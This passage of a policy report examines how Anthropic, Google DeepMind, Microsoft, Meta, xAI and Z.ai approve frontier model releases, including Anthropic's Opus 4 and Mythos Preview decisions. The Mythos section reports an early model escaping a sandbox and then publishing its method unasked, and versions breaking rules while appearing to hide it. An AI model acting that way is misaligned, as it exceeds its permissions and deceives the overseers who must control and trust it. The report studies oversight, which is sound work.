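The LTBT and the board vote on a Risk Report only when the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. This condition is stricter than Williams and Freund suggest when they describe it as applying to any decision that depends partly on that argument. If the argument plays only a partial role, Anthropic has to analyse its competitors in more detail, but the two executives can still approve the report themselves. The policy doesn't specify who judges how large the role is. If the executives do, they can avoid a vote by justifying the decision on other grounds.

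The trustees have more influence over outside reviews. At first Anthropic only had to consult them about the choice of reviewers, but since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, it has needed their approval. They can also request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must regularly brief them on training, tests and safeguards.

The right to request a review matters because Anthropic otherwise has to commission one only in rare cases, when the model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each declare that a report is too heavily redacted, but this doesn't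 require a review unless the model is also highly capable.

Outside reviewers would be especially useful to trustees who aren't AI specialists. One such trustee is Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic has announced. An economist would find it hard to tell whether testers had brought out a model's full ability at biology, but an expert reviewer could explain what was missing.

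The outside reviews will often come too late to affect a release, though. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and the two executives have ordinarily approved it by then. Reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the LTBT look at a report, and may require this. Earlier reviews would help most when the two bodies have to vote.

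A critical review could still have consequences, because the trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can put pressure on management. This is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model that customers are already using. Williams and Freund suggest a more direct check, in which the board must approve any model above a certain level of capability before Anthropic releases it. They expect the burden to be relatively small. This seems like a good idea, since it would affect only the few releases where a mistake could do the most harm.

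### A co-founder as reviewer

According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was Responsible Scaling Officer for the policy's first year, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, then took over. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the officer, so it doesn't show whether Kaplan still holds the post.

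Both officers held another senior job while serving as RSO. Anthropic also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy, so the RSO presumably leaves much of the daily work to others.

There is a decent case for giving the job to someone like Kaplan. A leading scientist can see when a test is too easy or when a reassuring result has another explanation, while a compliance lawyer might have to rely on the testers' judgment. The RSO also has to make sure the policy gets enough resources, and research teams are more likely to give up staff and computing power when a co-founder asks. A co-founder can probably also say no to the chief executive at less personal risk than an ordinary employee, who might worry about being pushed out for blocking a major launch.

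The case against is that Kaplan helped build the company whose products he reviews. A co-founder can expect to gain money and reputation from a successful model, and has probably worked closely with the chief executive for years. Even an honest co-founder may find the evidence for release more persuasive than an outsider would. Co-founders are also likely to believe the world is better off with their company at the frontier. Under version 3, the RSO helps decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so that belief can directly affect the decision.

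The RSO's duties also conflict with each other. The same officer oversees the work on safeguards and helps judge whether it's adequate. Suppose the team building a filter for questions about weapons falls behind schedule, partly because the RSO gave it too few engineers. If the RSO then calls the filter inadequate, the launch will be delayed and colleagues will ask why the filter wasn't ready. An officer who wasn't responsible for building the filter would find it easier to reject. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy and interprets its unclear passages, which gives one person a lot of influence over both the rules and the decisions.

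Anthropic could reduce these problems and still keep a scientist in the post, for example by having a different executive run the safeguards work. It could also require approval from someone with less to gain from a launch. Currently, both people who must approve an ordinary Risk Report are executives.

The strength of the RSO's veto also depends on who can replace the RSO, which the policy doesn't specify. If the chief executive can do it alone, they could get around a veto by appointing someone else. A co-founder's standing gives some protection against removal, but a less prominent successor might not have that protection. A rule that the board must approve the RSO's appointment and removal would protect anyone in the role.

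### Who hears complaints?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to create a way for employees to report breaches of the RSP, including anonymously, by the time its models needed ASL-3 protections. According to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 post, the company then set up a process for anonymous reports to the RSO.

The RSO was an awkward choice to receive reports of noncompliance. The RSO oversees the whole policy, so a report that staff skipped a required test is often also a complaint about the RSO's work. Under version 2, reports about the RSO's own conduct could go to one or more directors. For everything else, the board depended on the RSO to tell it about serious breaches and general trends.

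Version 3 is clearly better in this respect. Employees can choose who receives a report, and at least one of the options must be an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those investigators didn't substantiate, so it's harder for anyone to hide a complaint by dismissing it. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. But the policy doesn't require the director to be independent of management, so an executive who also sits on the board could fill that role.

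Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, it published an updated complaints policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible because an employee who notices a missing test may not know whether the rules required it and may not want to accuse a colleague.

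AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed the published complaints policy and found that it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that test models for Anthropic. Those testers may notice problems that employees miss. But AIWI stressed that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP and isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. An employee who thinks that Anthropic has followed the RSP but is about to release a dangerous model may have nothing to report under the policy. Such cases are more likely under version 3, because the company can now follow its rules and still accept a significant risk.

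## What do Anthropic's published decisions show?

Anthropic has published more about how it reached its release decisions than OpenAI has, though it wrote most of this record itself. It put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without proof that the model needed them, and it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public in April 2026. But as its models became too capable for its tests to measure well, Anthropic relied increasingly on the judgement of its own staff and executives.

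### The lapses of the first year

While rewriting its policy in October 2024, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the first version and listed four lapses, including the late evaluations and the tests that left out basic techniques. Staff had also replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy. In one area, they hadn't designed the tests to leave the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

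Anthropic dealt with three of the four mainly by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the wording about replacing tests, and noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet predict the margin with confidence. The only clear change in practice was that staff began tracking gaps such as the missing techniques.

The lapses are less serious than they sound. A deadline that makes people rush their tests is a poor one, and Anthropic wrote that the three extra days had produced better evaluations. Staff had also disclosed the missing techniques in their internal report. But a company that reviews itself can always decide that the rule was at fault, and no outsider seems to have checked whether there were only four lapses.

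### Why Claude Opus 4 got stricter safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing that model, Anthropic decided to prepare the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not tests showed that they were necessary.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, wrote a report on the model, and another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who made the decision. The report gave the highest score that any version of the model had reached during training, so a weaker final version couldn't make the model look safer.

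The table shows some of the results on biological weapons, including those for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time. For the virology scores, the models had five attempts.

| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the model improved people's plans for obtaining a weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
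| First virology task | Below 0.5 rules out the threshold, above 0.8 suggests the model has reached it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on weapons answered better than experts | More than 80% of 33 | 17 | 17 |

For the first test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio between the scores, 2.53, was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. But the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Opus 4 also exceeded the upper limit on one virology task. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, who questioned it over three days, reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process.

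Amodei and the RSO concluded that they couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so they released it with the ASL-3 safeguards, as version 2 of the policy required. The decision was also fairly easy because the safeguards were ready and they didn't have to delay the launch. Anthropic said it might return to the basic safeguards if further tests showed that they were enough.

The decision about Sonnet 4 is more debatable. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Participants in the planning trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more tests but didn't expect them to change its conclusion, and released Sonnet 4 with the basic safeguards. That decision was probably right, since Deloitte found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus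 4. Still, Anthropic treated doubt about Sonnet 4 more leniently than doubt about Opus 4.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the stress-testing team's criticism of the Opus 4 report, so outsiders can't tell whether the team challenged the main conclusion or only corrected details.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. The company had never held such a review before an internal release. On April 7, it announced that it wouldn't make the model generally available.

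Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

The 24-hour review didn't prevent some alarming behaviour. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Early versions also broke rules and appeared to hide it, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. One day of testing would probably catch only fairly common problems and miss behaviour this rare.

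Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. One reading in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* is that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter objected that Anthropic may have meant only that the danger was specific to hacking and didn't come from an uncontrollably powerful general intelligence.

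Both readings are partly right. Anthropic was more careful than its policy required, which reflects well on whoever made the decision. But the policy has no threshold for hacking, so different executives could have released the same model to everyone without breaking the policy.

It is also unclear who decided to limit the release. Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" to do so. It was more specific about who assessed how the new model changed the company's last Risk Report. Specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the RSO made the final determination. Anthropic didn't mention the chief executive in that passage, although he has to approve a full Risk Report.

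*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company published its analysis too late. The analysis was due when Anthropic publicly deployed the model, and the company treated April 7 as that date. Anthropic acknowledged that some outside pilot users had early versions, so whether the analysis was late depends on what counts as public deployment. Either way, Anthropic's staff had used the model for six weeks before the public could read about its risks. The current version of the policy does cover this situation. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed in public.

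### When the tests stopped being useful

Anthropic's hardest judgement about Mythos Preview was whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. That judgement had been easy for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided in advance that a score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would show that a model couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4 scored 0.355. Four staff members also spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could fully replace a junior colleague.

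Less than a year later, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on the same tasks and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. That was sensible, because the report would be useful even if the conclusion was wrong.

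Version 3 of the policy raised a different question. A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had several kinds of evidence:

- It surveyed 18 members of staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding software.
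- It measured how fast its models were improving. The pace had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysis put the break in the trend.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.
- It collected examples of the model's failures. In one of them, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly with identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement.

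Anthropic argued that the second and third results didn't cross the threshold, though they look as if they might. It had interviewed the people behind the recent improvements, who said they had made the key advances without much help from AI. It also argued that progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress.

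This argument is reasonable, especially the point about computing power. But Anthropic said the interviews were both its most direct evidence and the hardest to back up in public. It based its conclusion mainly on its daily use of the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic called this a "qualitative judgment" by the RSO, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. An experienced scientist's opinion is worth a lot here, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a score of 0.355.

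The survey was also weaker because Anthropic didn't follow up with the people who gave the more alarming answers. It suspected that discussing the question with them would have changed their answers, as had happened with the previous model. Those discussions could have cleared up misunderstandings, but questioning only the alarming answers tends to bias the results toward reassuring ones.

Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It also said that it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

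### Did Anthropic loosen its rules as models got closer?

Critics have accused Anthropic of relaxing its commitments just when they started to matter. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* did so in May 2025, just before the company released Opus 4. The dates give the accusation some support.

| Date | Change to the policy | What Anthropic released soon after |
|---|---|---|
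| May 14, 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Opus 4, eight days later |
| April 2, 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity | Mythos Preview, to partners, five days later |
| May 26, 2026 | New threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Opus 4.8, two days later, and Fable 5, two weeks later |

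The first change is the hardest to defend. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under this standard. The company called the revision minor. The old wording already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and few companies could stop a determined employee with the right access. But if Anthropic couldn't meet the original standard in time, it would have been better to say so openly than to change the standard.

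The April change is easier to defend. The earlier wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which most people would take to mean progress, not productivity. Anthropic said it made the edit because readers had found the text unclear. The timing is still awkward, because the company had been using Mythos Preview for five weeks, and a fourfold gain in productivity could have put the model over the threshold under the productivity reading that Anthropic ruled out.

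In the third case, Anthropic disclosed the problem with its threshold before changing it. It wrote in the Mythos Preview card that, on a "very literal reading" of the threshold, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to people trying to develop novel weapons. It judged the model by what it had meant the threshold to cover, and said it would probably revise the wording. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold when it can replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

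Anthropic had good reason to rewrite the threshold, because many existing models had already crossed it and so it wasn't a useful warning. But OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it used the document announcing the model to settle what an unclear rule meant. Both companies chose the interpretation that favored releasing the model.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered these critics individually. It replies generally in its update log, where it describes the policy as a living document and gives a short reason for each change. The critics are right about the timing, but Anthropic has also tightened some rules. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews.

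### The later Opus and Fable models

Anthropic kept a model of the Mythos class from the general public for only about two months. On June 9, 2026, it released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, went to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain risky subjects, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned this safeguard to be cautious and expected it to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

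The restriction on Mythos Preview was therefore effectively a postponement while Anthropic built safeguards. That makes it one of the clearer examples of a safety concern changing a release, although nobody has said whether the RSO or the internal critics had to push for it.

Anthropic assessed some of the Opus models mostly by comparing them with stronger ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model didn't go beyond what Anthropic's most capable model could already do. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, makes a similar comparison with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. These comparisons save work and are mostly sensible, but if Anthropic misjudged the stronger model, it will probably repeat the mistake for every model it compares with that one.

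Anthropic first published Fable 5's alignment risk as "low" and corrected it to "very low" on June 25, sixteen days after the launch. This may have been an editing mistake, but it was in one of the document's most important conclusions.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating back to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. METR, which later reviewed this part of the report, tended to agree that the risk was low but found the reasoning inadequate. On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the higher rating, as version 3 of the policy allows.

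Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports an unclear test result that the company seems to have treated differently from one in 2025. Anthropic ran the model without its safeguards on a test of political influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured the effect on simulated people. Both are real weaknesses, but Anthropic seems to have done no more than label the result inconclusive, whereas an unclear result for Opus 4 in 2025 led to stricter safeguards.

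Outsiders have also become more sceptical about the research threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Two days later, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) analysed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and discussed the finding on automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Helping engineers is still a long way from replacing all of them, but the RSO's judgement gets harder to accept on trust as the models improve.

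### How deep were the reviews?

The reviewers of Opus 4 and Mythos Preview received the testers' written findings and colleagues' comments. OpenAI has rarely published as much about what its Safety Advisory Group read.

Anthropic hasn't said how many days the executives spent on either decision, but some testers were clearly short of time. Outside evaluators who tested Mythos Preview on AI research could run only a limited number of experiments, and Anthropic treated their results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

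The internal critics are independent of the people who write the reports, but not of the company. Anthropic also showed its internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it removed from the public report on Mythos Preview's alignment risk and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, which is a useful check on excessive secrecy. More recently, Anthropic has asked Claude to review its risk assessments, including the one in the August Risk Report. A model can read a long document quickly and has no career to protect, but it may share the blind spots of the model under review, so its approval shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

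Anthropic's accounts of how it made the two decisions record no disagreement with either outcome. The closest thing to dissent in the Mythos Preview material is that one person in 18 thought the model could already replace a junior researcher. The staff who worked on these reviews may have agreed, or Anthropic may have left out their objections. Anthropic could show which by publishing the stress-testing team's critique with each system card, redacted where necessary.

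Current and former employees could provide another check, but none seems to have given a detailed public account of Anthropic's reviews. Outsiders know about the rushed tests of GPT-4o because OpenAI's staff talked to reporters, and about the Deployment Safety Board partly because executives testified under oath in a lawsuit. Anthropic's reviews may have gone more smoothly, or its staff may have had fewer reasons to talk about them.

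## Who approves releases at other developers?

An internal forum approves new models at Google DeepMind. Senior executives make the decision at Microsoft and Meta, while xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai don't seem to have said publicly who decides. Outsiders know much less about individual releases at these companies than at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the written rules are often the main evidence.

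### Google DeepMind's forum and councils

Google DeepMind develops Google's Gemini models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says its Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Google separately reviews the products it builds on those models, through expert risk reviews and several other forums. A new Gemini model and a chatbot that uses it should therefore pass separate reviews.

If Google can't release a model without the forum's consent, the forum has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But Google doesn't seem to have published who sits on the forum, how it reaches decisions or whether a senior executive can overrule it. Its approval means a lot if safety staff there can block a release, but if its members are the managers in charge of launching Gemini, approval shows little more than that management wanted to launch.

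Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which consists of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google says the council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, and contrasts it with the forums that review particular launches. By that description, the council is not a counterpart to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though both include directors.

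Google's safety framework used to name more of the company's internal bodies. Version 2.0, from February 2025, listed three councils that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI developers, found no named decision-maker in the current version.

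Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires approval from "the appropriate governance function". This is probably the Launch Review forum, but Google doesn't name it there. The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed most of the update but objected that Google doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

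Google may have left the names out because large companies often reorganise their committees, and if the framework named them, Google would have to amend it each time. It could avoid this by keeping a current list on its website.

### What Google's approvers must consider

If Google had a new model that was unusually good at hacking, staff would first test whether it had reached a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for the level of capability beyond which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither level, its risk automatically counts as acceptable under Google's framework.

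If the model has reached the critical level for hacking, staff build safeguards, test them and estimate how much risk remains. They also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The approvers can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access to the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, can also consider how capable and well protected other companies' models are. But it doesn't require a public announcement or its board's consent to do so. OpenAI requires an announcement when it formally relaxes its requirements because of a competitor, and Anthropic requires its board's consent when the comparison plays a major role.

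The framework also lets Google skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, provided the governance function accepts the risk. An updated model needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the added capability could undermine the earlier case for release. The rule for updates depends on Google recognizing when an update meets both conditions.

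Once a model reaches one of Google's levels for automated AI research or for evading oversight, the people who approve public releases must also approve high-risk uses inside the company, such as having the model automate research. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this rule is sensible.

### Two Gemini releases

Google's best-documented decision is probably the release of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Google DeepMind published a report on the model's risks, which Google says covers "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The UK AI Security Institute had early access, and outside evaluators such as Apollo Research assessed the model. This is good evidence that Google assessed the model in a structured way, but much weaker evidence about which body approved the release, because "we" could mean anyone at the company.

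Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the report was still missing. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google then published a model card that one AI governance expert called meagre. A spokesperson said a more complete report would appear "once per model family", according to Fortune. The expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding, which can behave very differently from the original.

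Google's staff may have finished testing before the launch and then needed a few weeks to prepare the results for publication, so the late report doesn't prove that the review was late. But if the approvers had a usable summary in March, Google could have published a shortened version of it with the model.

Google told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had fully implemented its framework. The institute found no mention of an internal or external audit in the framework, so outsiders mostly have to rely on Google's own statement.

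### Microsoft's executives and product reviews

Microsoft used to review OpenAI's models through the joint Deployment Safety Board. For its own frontier models, it relies on its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it updated in February 2026. OpenAI has a separate document with the same name.

The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft doesn't name these officers or limit who can be a delegate. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the policy, but the policy doesn't specify whether Crampton also approves models.

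Microsoft staff first screen a model with general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If it performs at a frontier level, they test it for dangerous abilities and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or lower. Microsoft promises that if it can't do this, it will pause development and deployment until it can. That is stricter than version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which lets Anthropic go ahead despite a significant risk.

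The executives receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards, along with a recommendation. It has to make the case that:

1. the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium,
2. the model's benefits outweigh the risk that remains, and
3. the safeguards and documentation will let Microsoft deploy the model securely.

The executives must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. This duty is useful because a weak test can easily make a dangerous model look safe. But the policy doesn't require anyone to write the case against release. Anthropic's executives at least receive their colleagues' criticism with the report.

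Two of the five dangers that Microsoft tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, don't have thresholds yet. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists an update to "address loss of control risks" among the year's achievements. Microsoft has added both dangers to its framework, but it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Its executives therefore have no published standard for rejecting a model on either ground.

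The framework also probably doesn't cover most of OpenAI's models. It governs frontier models that Microsoft develops itself, and Microsoft applies its screening to another company's model if it retrains that model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into a product without such retraining, the main check is more likely to be its "central pre-release oversight process", which applies to its AI products generally.

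Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, or about ten per working day. At that rate, either many of the reviews were fairly quick or Microsoft has a lot of reviewers. It also supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, roughly three times the yearly rate between 2019 and 2023. More than 30% of these concerned AI agents, and about 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers.

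These totals show that Microsoft often reviews its products, but not how often a review changed a product. The earlier facial recognition refusal is better evidence that reviews have an effect, although it didn't concern the release of a frontier model.

### Meta's Chief AI Officer

Meta has been more specific than Google about who approves releases. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the risk a model would pose without safeguards. If they rate it high or critical, Meta can't release the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The two executives can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release.

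It is less clear whether the Chief AI Officer and the director both have to agree. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the director decides, but in another, every deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second reading seems more likely because the director reports to the Chief AI Officer.

That makes the Chief AI Officer's independence important. Alexandr Wang runs AI at Meta and joined the company to lead a new team working on artificial general intelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. The executive who approves a model therefore also leads its development. Anthropic has a similar problem with its co-founders, but it requires two executives to approve a Risk Report.

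Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports will ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the director and an internal governance team, so an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer approved a model improperly would be complaining partly to the Chief AI Officer. Meta could fix this by sending such complaints to its board, which already oversees compliance.

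The Future of Life Institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which it thought undermined the company's reasonable whistleblowing policy. Such agreements can discourage former employees from describing how reviews worked.

Before Meta tries out a model on a small percentage of its users, staff must do a preliminary risk assessment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than those Meta has already deployed. This rule would have helped Microsoft in 2022, when it ran this kind of experiment with an early GPT-4 in India.

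Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, including its reasons for the release decision and the internal process behind it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced such a report for the Muse Spark model. This is a stronger commitment than Meta's earlier practice suggested. In 2025, according to Fortune, critics complained that Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

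Meta has also delayed the release of a model, code-named Avocado, according to a March 2026 New York Times report described by MediaPost. The report cited three people with knowledge of the change. The delay is only weak evidence of a strict review, because companies also delay models that perform badly or aren't finished.

### xAI's unnamed decision-maker

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the Grok models. Its framework, which took effect on June 30, makes safety evaluations "a precondition for release" to the public (xAI, 2026). The company will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, given the likelihood and scale of potential harm and the quality of the safeguards. It can also limit some features to trusted customers.

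xAI doesn't name the person or committee that makes this judgement. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but gives them no stated power over a release. It also refers to risk tiers without defining them, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has failed.

xAI's June framework is still an improvement on its August 2025 policy, in which the company argued that a model's benefits might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the thresholds in the August policy were effectively non-binding because nothing tied a breach to a release decision. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the June framework took effect.

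Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that xAI violated the old policy shortly after publishing it, when it released Grok Code Fast 1. The report relies on company documents, which makes it stronger than an anonymous complaint. If it is right, either nobody compared the model with the policy before the launch, or somebody did and released it anyway. The second would be worse, but an outsider can't tell which happened without knowing who was responsible.

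xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described tests for harmful manipulation and for help with weapons and cyberattacks. These tests show that xAI assesses at least some models under its framework, but they don't show who read the results.

### Amazon and Z.ai

Amazon has a written Frontier Model Safety Framework, one of twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework's existence alone doesn't establish who applies its rules or how strictly.

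Z.ai has been relatively open among Chinese developers, but the name of any person or body that approves its releases doesn't appear to be public. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and said it had not yet published an official safety framework. Its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks. Z.ai also signed an industry commitment that asks companies to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security.

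Z.ai may well have an internal review. It told the institute that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests put a model above its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defined as a level that bars deployment. Such a policy presumably requires somebody to decide when a model has exceeded the threshold. But Z.ai reported the policy itself, in answer to a multiple-choice question, and hasn't published the threshold.

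### The companies compared

Few developers have an executive whose main job is to challenge risky decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a related role but didn't describe it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study predates the 2026 frameworks, but Microsoft still doesn't identify its approving executives.

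In the table, "not established" means that the company's own documents may contain the answer, so the label shouldn't count against the company. A company marked "nothing public found" may still review its releases.

| Body | Power | Who sits on it | Known decisions | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Nothing public found | Google published its reasons for releasing Gemini 3 Pro, but the forum's part is not established | Company's own account |
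| Google: AGI Futures Council | Advises on long-term questions | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Nothing public found | Company's own account |
| Microsoft: Executive Officers or delegates | Make the final decision on Microsoft's frontier models | Executives responsible for AI governance, not named in the policy | Not established | Policy text |
| Microsoft: pre-release product reviews | Check products and sensitive uses | Not established | Nearly 2,500 product reviews and more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in a year | Company totals |
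| Meta: Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | Rate the risk, require safeguards and approve releases | Alexandr Wang and the director | Report published on Muse Spark | Policy text and company's own account |
| xAI: nothing public found | Release requires an acceptable level of risk | Nothing public found | Grok Code Fast 1 released, reportedly in breach of policy | Policy text and press report |
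| Amazon: not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | METR's list, which shows that a policy exists |
| Z.ai: nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Company's survey answers |

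## What can outsiders check?

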